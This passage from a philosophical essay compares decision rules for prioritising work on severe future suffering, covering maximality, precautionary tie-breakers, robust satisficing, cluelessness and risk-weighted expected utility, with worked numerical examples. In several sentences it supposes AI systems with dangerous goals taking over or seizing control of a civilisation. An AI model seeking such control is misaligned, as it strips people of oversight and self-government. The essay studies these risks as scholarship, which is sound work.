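Mogensen finds the rule plausible because it doesn't require a preference that the evidence doesn't support, but he acknowledges two problems. First, it can permit an option that isn't best under any probability. Suppose a third programme provides half the benefit of each of the others, minus one unit for administration. At every value of *p*, either Targeted or Broad does better, but neither does better at every value, so maximality permits the third programme too. Someone who wanted to hedge might not mind this. Second, the rule can let you give up a certain gain, as in an example from Adam Elga. You are offered two bets in a row on the same event. One wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and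 the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $5. If the probability of the event could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, maximality lets you refuse each bet in turn.

### Precaution as a tie-breaker

Stewart's paper gives some reason for caution to people who hope that deep uncertainty will rescue the precautionary principle. Peterson, who formulated the rule of preferring the option less likely to end in catastrophe, had proved that versions of the principle conflict with other norms of rational choice. Defenders replied that his proofs assume we can compare the value of any two outcomes, and that we often can't. Stewart proves similar results without assuming that we can compare all outcomes in value or all likelihoods.

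One result is that a version of Peterson's rule conflicts almost immediately with the claim that accepting the greater risk is permissible in at least one of the cases the rule covers, because the claim permits something the rule forbids. A defender of the rule could reject the claim, but would then have to hold that no benefit ever justifies such an increase in risk, and appealing to general uncertainty would not help.

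Stewart then considers a gentler way to include precaution, based on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. We first discard every option that isn't best under at least one probability function in the set, then use gamma-maximin to choose among the rest. Both programmes survive the first step if Omar uses the wide range, and he funds Targeted, but only Broad survives if he uses the narrow one. Focusing on the worst case can therefore settle a choice that expected value leaves open, but can't overrule expected value when every probability function in the set favours the same option. Paul Bartha and others reverse the order, so that we first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected value. Stewart suggests that strong supporters of precaution may prefer this version.

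### Doing well enough across the range

People who advise governments on long-term policy often use another approach, robust satisficing. They look for an option that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of plausible scenarios, even if it is rarely the best. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and Robert Lempert used this approach to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert tested the policies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and measured each policy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy under the same assumptions. The combined policy could do better than taxes alone if, for example, companies and households differed in their preferences and could learn about new technology by adopting it.

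Suppose Omar counts a programme as good enough if its expected suffering is within 25 units of the better programme's. Targeted is good enough at every *p* from 0 to 0.001, since it is never more than 21.8 units worse than Broad. Broad is not good enough once *p* is above about 0.00047, and at 0.001 it is 78 units worse than Targeted. Robust satisficing therefore favours Targeted.

If Omar requires programmes to be within 10 units, neither passes everywhere, so he has to ask which passes in more of the range. Targeted passes in 88 per cent of it and Broad in 32 per cent. But if he measures the range in orders of magnitude, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, Targeted passes in only about 15 per cent and Broad in 92 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this kind of worry themselves, since a measure of how many scenarios an option does well in looks very much like a probability, but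 they think there may be an answer. They also compare the approach to approval voting, in which voters can approve several candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. This helps explain why someone might settle for "good enough", but Omar would still have to decide how many votes each part of the range gets.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

These calculations assume that we know what each programme does. But an action's indirect effects may matter more than its intended ones and be much harder to predict. Mogensen repeats a story about a boy who pulled another child, supposedly Adolf Hitler, out of the Danube.

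His main example compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and the evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The second looks far better on these figures, but saving lives may also increase the future population, or decrease it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population could mean both more innovation and more damage to the environment. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction. If the future could hold enough people, even a tiny change in that risk would matter more than the life saved today.

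Mogensen concludes that some reasonable probability function probably ranks Make-A-Wish higher, so under maximality we may give to either. He can't prove that our probabilities should be so spread out, and he relies partly on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but says he doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

Mogensen doubts that this argument favours charities that aim directly at the far future, because we have so little evidence that they achieve their aims. The same doubt applies to s-risk work. If a programme makes the Worst future less likely on some reasonable probabilities and more likely on others, maximality may permit us to fund it but can't require it.

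A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, accept this for some cases, using the philosopher Hilary Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. In a case of simple cluelessness, helping someone across a street might change the traffic and so cause a future dictator to be born, but it is just as likely to prevent it. In complex cluelessness, we have real evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it, as with the effects of bednets on population. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two sides balanced exactly.

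Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't help much either, because we can't tell which long-run effects fall below any given threshold. Gathering more evidence may sometimes help, but it also has unknown long-run effects. Thorstad and Mogensen instead defend simple rules of thumb for everyday decisions. Their argument is about how to choose sensibly with limited time and knowledge, so it doesn't show which far-future project has the best consequences.

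### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Using a range for *p* also assumes that we have the right list of futures. The debate in 2025 and 2026 has focused on unawareness, meaning that we haven't thought of some important possibilities and have only a vague idea of others. DiGiovanni, who wrote the guide to s-risks discussed earlier, is one of the main participants.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, uses the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, which is an obvious response to the digital-labour scenario. The campaign might prevent an atrocity, but it might also make people more sympathetic to AI systems with dangerous goals, and so help those systems take over. If we hadn't thought of the second effect until today, we should wonder what else we have missed and whether it would count for or against the campaign. The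 possibilities we think of depend on our interests and on whom we talk to, so they aren't a random sample.

DiGiovanni would therefore evaluate a strategy by a set of expected values, one for each plausible way to fill in the missing detail. One strategy is better than another only if it is better under all of them. This is maximality again, applied to a much wider set. In a worked example, research on controlling AI systems changes the probability of a permanent AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. DiGiovanni says these numbers are made up, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

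According to the essay, an intervention must aim at a good outcome, and it must make that outcome more likely without causing something worse. S-risk work seems stronger on the first requirement, since nearly everyone agrees that vast, severe suffering is bad. It is much weaker on the second, because we may be sure that the Worst future would be terrible and still not know whether a particular campaign would make it less likely.

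DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the full argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that a better-informed version of ourselves would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any action, over the whole universe, is that vague.

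It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on those grounds. We may still have reason to be honest or compassionate, so this doesn't mean that nothing matters. But if the case for concentrating on the worst futures depends on total consequences, this conclusion would remove it, along with the case for concentrating on anything else.

Critics have questioned all three premises. One objection is that we make good decisions in daily life without knowing everything that might happen. DiGiovanni replies that our ignorance matters only when the comparison depends on arbitrary guesses, as it rarely does in small, familiar problems. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum post, asks why trying to become less clueless shouldn't be better than acting at random. New information can mislead us, but that happens in every subject, and we don't usually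 conclude that learning is pointless. This seems to me the most serious objection to the third premise, which covers every pair of actions and so fails if even one comparison can be justified. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* similarly calls it "wildly premature" to treat complete cluelessness as settled.

A weaker version of the argument could still matter a great deal to s-risk work. In the comments on the forum post, one reader who works on animal welfare said they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety, and specifically on s-risks, without DiGiovanni's essays.

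### Are strategies easier to judge than outcomes?

Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, had already argued for a more hopeful view. Chess players can't predict how a game will unfold, but they know not to lose pieces without good reason. Politicians and engineers also plan successfully without detailed forecasts. Vinding accepts that strategies become harder to judge as our aims get larger, but expects us to remain less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes. He suggests promoting cooperation and concern for suffering, in addition to the movement-building he recommends elsewhere.

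Chess does show that someone can have one of the two kinds of uncertainty without the other. But players know which strategies work because people have finished millions of games and seen who won, whereas nobody has seen how an attempt to influence the far future turned out. DiGiovanni similarly replies that people who rely on rules of thumb need some reason to believe that following them leads to better consequences overall. The disagreement is quite direct, because promoting concern for suffering could include the campaign for digital minds that DiGiovanni finds impossible to evaluate.

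Vinding may still be right about some strategies, and he warns that some that look promising could prove harmful. But if he is right, his reply mostly supports broad work. The Center for Reducing Suffering likewise recommends working on risk factors shared by several dangers, partly because this should hold up better under uncertainty. Neither argument strongly supports a narrow programme aimed at one terrible future.

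### Does deep uncertainty support maximin?

Ruth might say that this favours her, because she has no probabilities she trusts and gamma-maximin becomes maximin when we can't exclude any. But she would have to be equally open-minded about the probability that her own programme will backfire. Suppose *p* is at most 0.001. If the chance that Targeted causes a Worst future that would not otherwise have happened could be as high as 1 in 11,500, the highest expected suffering with Targeted is as great as with Broad. If that chance could be any higher, gamma-maximin favours Broad. This assumes that Broad can't backfire in the same way. Ruth can therefore justify Targeted only if she can rule out a small probability that she will cause the Worst future, despite being unable to rule out a much higher probability that it will happen anyway.

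As with minimax regret, it is hard to rule out that research or political campaigns will backfire, and it gets harder the less she thinks anyone can know about the far future. Deep uncertainty can therefore support a focus on the worst futures if we add a pessimistic rule and good evidence that the work won't backfire, but it doesn't support maximin by itself.

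## Can worse outcomes get extra weight when probabilities are known?

Ruth's case for maximin depends on not having probabilities. Omar, who has them, weights each future exactly in proportion to its probability. He could instead keep his probabilities and still give the worse futures some extra weight. The best-developed theory of this kind is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in a 2013 book. (Utility here is a measure of how good an outcome is.)

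Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains the idea with a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the chances are even. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first because she cares more about how the trip goes if it goes badly. Her reason can't be that later species matter less to her, since she gets the same pleasure from every new one.

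### How the rule works

We first rank an option's outcomes from worst to best. Each outcome then gets the weight

R(chance of an outcome at least this good) − R(chance of a better one),

and the option's risk-weighted expected utility is the sum of its utilities multiplied by these weights. R is the risk function, which represents a person's attitude to risk. It turns each probability into another number between 0 and 1, and it always rises as the probability rises, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1.

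If R(x) = x, the weights equal the probabilities, and the rule is the same as maximising expected value. If R(x) = x<sup>*k*</sup> with *k* above 1, worse outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and better outcomes get less. At *k* = 1.5, Sheila's even chance of 100 species has a weight of 0.5<sup>1.5</sup>, or 0.35, so the second reserve is worth about 35 species to her. She chooses the first reserve at any *k* above about 1.03.

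A worst outcome with a small probability *p* gets a weight of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is very close to *k* × *p*. The table compares this with its weight under the other two rules.

| Probability of the worst outcome | Weight under expected value | Weight at *k* = 1.5 | Weight at *k* = 2.6 | Weight under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 65% | 84% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 100% |
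| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.26% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.00015% | 0.00026% | 100% |

I set *k* to 2.6 because that is about the highest reasonable value on Buchak's view. She thinks it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but close to the limit. She calls these numbers very speculative. As *k* grows without bound, the rule approaches maximin, which she considers unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

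### The three futures again

Unlike maximin, this rule gives Omar a reason to make the Worst future less likely. If the Prevention programme cuts that future's probability from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, its weight at *k* = 1.5 falls from 1.5 per cent to 0.0015 per cent. Under this rule, moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one is always an improvement.

The rule does little to strengthen the case for the Targeted programme, though. Under expected value, Targeted beats Broad when *p* is above about 1 in 4,600. At *k* = 2.6, that threshold falls only to about 1 in 5,300. The change is small because the Bad future is also one of the worse outcomes, so its weight rises from about 10 per cent to about 24 per cent, and most of Broad's benefit comes from reducing suffering there.

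Risk aversion makes more difference if the rival programme helps only in the best case. Suppose it removed all 10 units of suffering from the Ordinary future and did nothing else. Targeted would then beat it when *p* was above about 1 in 11,000 under expected value, and above about 1 in 34,000 at *k* = 2.6.

If *p* is one in a million, Omar would need a *k* of about 2,000 to choose Targeted over Broad. A birdwatcher that averse to risk would rather see one species for certain than have a 99.7 per cent chance of seeing 100.

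### Pettigrew's model of human survival

The rule has a much larger effect in Pettigrew's model, which counts happiness as well as the suffering considered so far. The model has four possible futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the long miserable future, as many people suffer for as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. In the third, humanity goes extinct within a century. The fourth covers everything in between. One unit of utility is one year of human life at the level of the long happy future.

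| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight at *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 in 10 million |
| Middling | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 | about 1.5 in 100 |
| Long miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

A donor can give to either of two imaginary charities or do nothing. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

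Under expected value, the Happy Future Fund is clearly best. It adds about a billion units, because the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, and 100 times as likely. At *k* = 1.5, the ranking reverses. The Quiet End Foundation adds about 9 million units, and the Happy Future Fund subtracts about the same amount.

The extra weight on the miserable future is only a small part of the reason. Its weight rises from 1 to 1.5 in 10 million, while the happy future's weight falls from 100 to 0.3 in 10 million. A best outcome with a small probability *q* gets a weight of *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is far smaller than *q*. In this model, risk aversion mainly makes people almost ignore a small chance of a very good outcome.

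Pettigrew finds that the result holds at *k* = 1.5 and above whatever the probability of extinction, but that it is more sensitive to other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future three times as good, a donor with *k* = 1.5 would favour the Happy Future Fund again, but a donor with *k* = 1.6 would not, even if that future were eight times as good. If the charities also spent money on improving the future should humanity survive, the ranking could again depend on exactly how risk averse the donor was.

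The probability of the miserable future matters too. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, *k* would have to be about 230 before the Quiet End Foundation ranked above doing nothing. The middling future is likely and worth much more than extinction, so a moderately risk-averse donor would not give it up to avoid so small a danger. Maximin would treat the two probabilities alike.

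Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to find that conclusion absurd enough to justify rejecting the view of value behind it, or the assumption that only outcomes matter, but he remains agnostic. One could also reject the risk-weighted rule.

### Does risk aversion favour preventing extinction?

Pettigrew challenges longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the most urgent priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and they think risk aversion seems to strengthen their case. The projects they discuss are meant to prevent catastrophes, and risk-averse people usually have more reason to do that.

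Whether risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing extinction depends on which outcome is worst. If extinction is the worst, preventing it is like buying insurance. In Pettigrew's model it is partly like buying a lottery ticket, because most of the expected benefit comes from the 1 in 100,000 chance of a happy future. Even without the miserable future in the model, risk aversion at *k* = 1.5 cuts the benefit of the Happy Future Fund from about a billion units to about 6 million. This weakens the case for preventing extinction, although 6 million is still far more than the roughly 7,000 years of life that Pettigrew estimates the same money could add by saving 100 young children.

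Greaves and MacAskill's argument is stronger for their other main example, in which an AI system or an authoritarian ruler takes control of a civilisation that becomes large and lasts a long time. Many people will live in that future whether or not the donor's efforts succeed, and the aim is to make their lives better. A risk-averse donor has good reason to support this work if it makes a miserable future less likely.

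Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a similar point against Pettigrew. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work directly on its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the probability of that future, making the middling and happy futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

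The model's numbers support them. The Quiet End Foundation cuts the probability of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000. A charity that made the same cut without making extinction more likely would add about 15 million units at *k* = 1.5 instead of 9 million. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since many people want children. Violent attempts could make a miserable future more likely.

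### What happens elsewhere in the universe

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calculates that Pettigrew's model ranks extinction above survival once *k* is above about 1.38. But he thinks the model is biased against survival because it treats extinction as risk-free. After human extinction, other animals would still live on Earth, and whatever replaced humans, perhaps an AI system with values unlike ours, could be worse.

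His other objection is that the rule ranks whole outcomes, including everything the donor can't affect. Suppose you can add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain, or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. At *k* = 2, the certain option is worth 2 and the gamble 1.75. Now suppose the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. If we rank the totals, the certain option is worth 5.4 and the gamble about 5.6, so the gamble now ranks higher. This happens because the total is uncertain whichever option you choose, and the gamble adds relatively little to that uncertainty.

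Mogensen then applies this to human survival. He supposes there is a 60 per cent chance that no life exists elsewhere, a 20 per cent chance that life elsewhere adds 10<sup>25</sup> units of happiness, and a 20 per cent chance that it adds as much misery. Under these assumptions, survival is better than extinction for every whole number *k* up to 21. A happy universe would be a million times better than our happy future alone, so our happy future now falls somewhere in the middle of the ranking, where the rule reduces its small probability much less.

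Mogensen acknowledges that these figures are very crude. A donor could also reply that they care only about the difference they make, not about the total. But anyone who wants to give extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world has to account for the rest of the universe. A limit on the badness of the whole world raised the same difficulty, and it seems just as odd here that a choice between two charities should depend on how common happy aliens are.

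### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Buchak's theory permits many attitudes to risk, so it doesn't require Omar to be risk averse. She and Pettigrew give a separate argument for risk aversion, that we should respect the risk attitudes of the people our choices affect. Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader has to decide quickly whether to go on, and if she falls, they all fall. Five would take the risk to reach the summit and three would rather go down, and Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down. When a choice could harm people, he says, we should give extra weight to those who are more averse to risk. Most people are fairly risk averse, and future people probably will be too.

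Buchak's version is stricter. If we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-averse one that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive with them unbelted, but can fix the belts and make them late without asking. Buchak admits she can't explain why caution should be the default.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the hikers example supports a simpler principle, that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

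They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. Suppose you could have a child now who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and would certainly have a satisfactory life. Whichever you choose, you should have chosen differently by the standards of the child you have.

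Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) that no known way of combining people's interests solves the problem. One way is to work out how good an option is for each person, using their own attitude to risk, and add up the results. This gives no answer for someone who might never exist, since they have no level of welfare in futures where they don't exist. Another way is to add up everyone's welfare first and apply the risk function to the total. This works when we don't know who will exist, but it can override what everyone wants.

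Pettigrew gives an example of this in his reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). Asa and Bea can either have 2 units each for certain or take a gamble in which one gets 5 and the other gets nothing, with even chances. Both are risk averse and prefer the certain 2 units. But the gamble always produces a total of 5 units and the safe option only 4, so anyone who cares about the total will choose the gamble, however risk averse they are.

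Pettigrew accepts this. He says we owe the people affected a justification for the attitude to risk we use, but not necessarily for the choice that results. This is consistent, but it weakens the appeal to respect. Asa and Bea both said they wanted the safe option, and they are unlikely to be satisfied if we tell them that we used their own caution to reach the opposite decision.

Donors can still choose to be risk averse, but other donors with the same evidence and values can choose a different attitude to risk without making a mistake.

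### Why known probabilities may be a better starting point

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak argues that risk aversion is a better foundation for worst-case principles than ambiguity aversion (pessimism about imprecise probabilities). Either can support giving the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other cases, but she thinks only risk aversion correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold these principles.

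Ruth's position shows why this is plausible. If she is worried about the Worst future because of what would happen to its victims, she should still be worried after someone measures its probability precisely. Ambiguity aversion would then no longer give her a reason to put extra weight on that future, even if the probability turned out to be quite high, but risk aversion still would. To argue from risk aversion, Ruth also has to state openly how much extra weight she wants to give the worst case.

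Buchak's paper on climate policy gives a numerical example of this. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of 6 degrees of warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people. If that warming doesn't happen, they are better off by 500 because nobody had to limit emissions. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of that warming to 1 per cent but gives up the 500.

| Attitude of future people | Unrestricted emissions | Limited emissions |
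|---|---|---|
| Expected value (*k* = 1) | −25 | −100 |
| Risk averse (*k* = 2.5) | −764 | −248 |
| Maximin | −10,000 | −10,000 |

Expected value favours unrestricted emissions here, while a strongly risk-averse person would limit them. Because we don't know future people's attitudes to risk, Buchak thinks we should assume they are very risk averse and adopt the limits, even if that means giving up a lot. But she says we should not do so "without limit". In this example, a person with *k* = 2.5 would reject the limits if they meant giving up more than about 1,090 units, instead of the 500 assumed here.

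Under maximin, the two policies tie because they have the same worst outcome. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes would favour unrestricted emissions. So Buchak's rule is a much better choice for someone who wants a principled reason for precaution.

Unlike the far future, the climate example involves a disaster with a probability of 5 per cent, so giving it about 12 per cent of the weight has a large effect. If the limits instead cut the chance from 5 in a million to 1 in a million, even someone with *k* = 2.5 would choose unrestricted emissions, because choosing the limits would mean giving up an almost certain 500 units.

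### A middle position for s-risk advocates?

For someone like Omar, who cares only about reducing suffering, the rule is a middle position that changes very little. Within the limits Buchak thinks reasonable, it multiplies the weight of a very unlikely worst future by at most about 2.6. Omar's estimates of *p* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so better evidence about the probability would matter much more than deciding how risk averse to be. The extra weight also strengthens the case for other projects that aim at fairly bad futures, as the comparison with Broad showed.

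Giving worse outcomes extra weight makes much more difference for people who also value happiness and are choosing between s-risk work and securing a wonderful future. In Pettigrew's model, under expected value, a charity working directly against the miserable future would have to cut that future's probability by a tenth of 1 per cent to do as much good as the Happy Future Fund. At *k* = 1.5, any cut would be better, because the Happy Future Fund counts as harmful. An advocate could therefore defend prioritising s-risks without claiming that suffering matters more than happiness, or that the miserable future is as likely as the happy one.

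An advocate who uses this defence must give up Ruth's claim that nobody needs probabilities, and must accept that the priority disappears if the miserable future is unlikely enough. They must also explain why the rest of the universe doesn't cancel out their risk aversion. The rule doesn't prevent fanaticism either, because although it greatly reduces the weight of a mugger's unlikely promises, it slightly increases the weight of equally unlikely threats.

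Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another problem. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia and a 70 per cent chance that every one becomes a utopia, and that this gamble is not worth taking under our risk-averse rule. We can end our own civilisation now and do nothing about a neighbouring planet. Or we can wait for a technology, with a 50 per cent chance of working, that would let us prevent civilisation on both planets. Waiting cuts the chance of a dystopia on the neighbouring planet from 30 to 15 per cent. But if a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0, then at *k* = 2 ending our civilisation now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. The rule therefore favours giving up the chance to prevent a gamble that is too dangerous to take under the same rule.

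Waiting scores worse because it also halves the chance of a utopia. Under the rule, this cuts the weight of the best outcome from 49 to about 12 per cent, while the weight of the worst falls only from 51 to about 28 per cent. Someone who counted only suffering would wait, since to them a utopia is no better than an empty planet. The problem arises for people who also value happiness, and they have the most to gain from the rule.
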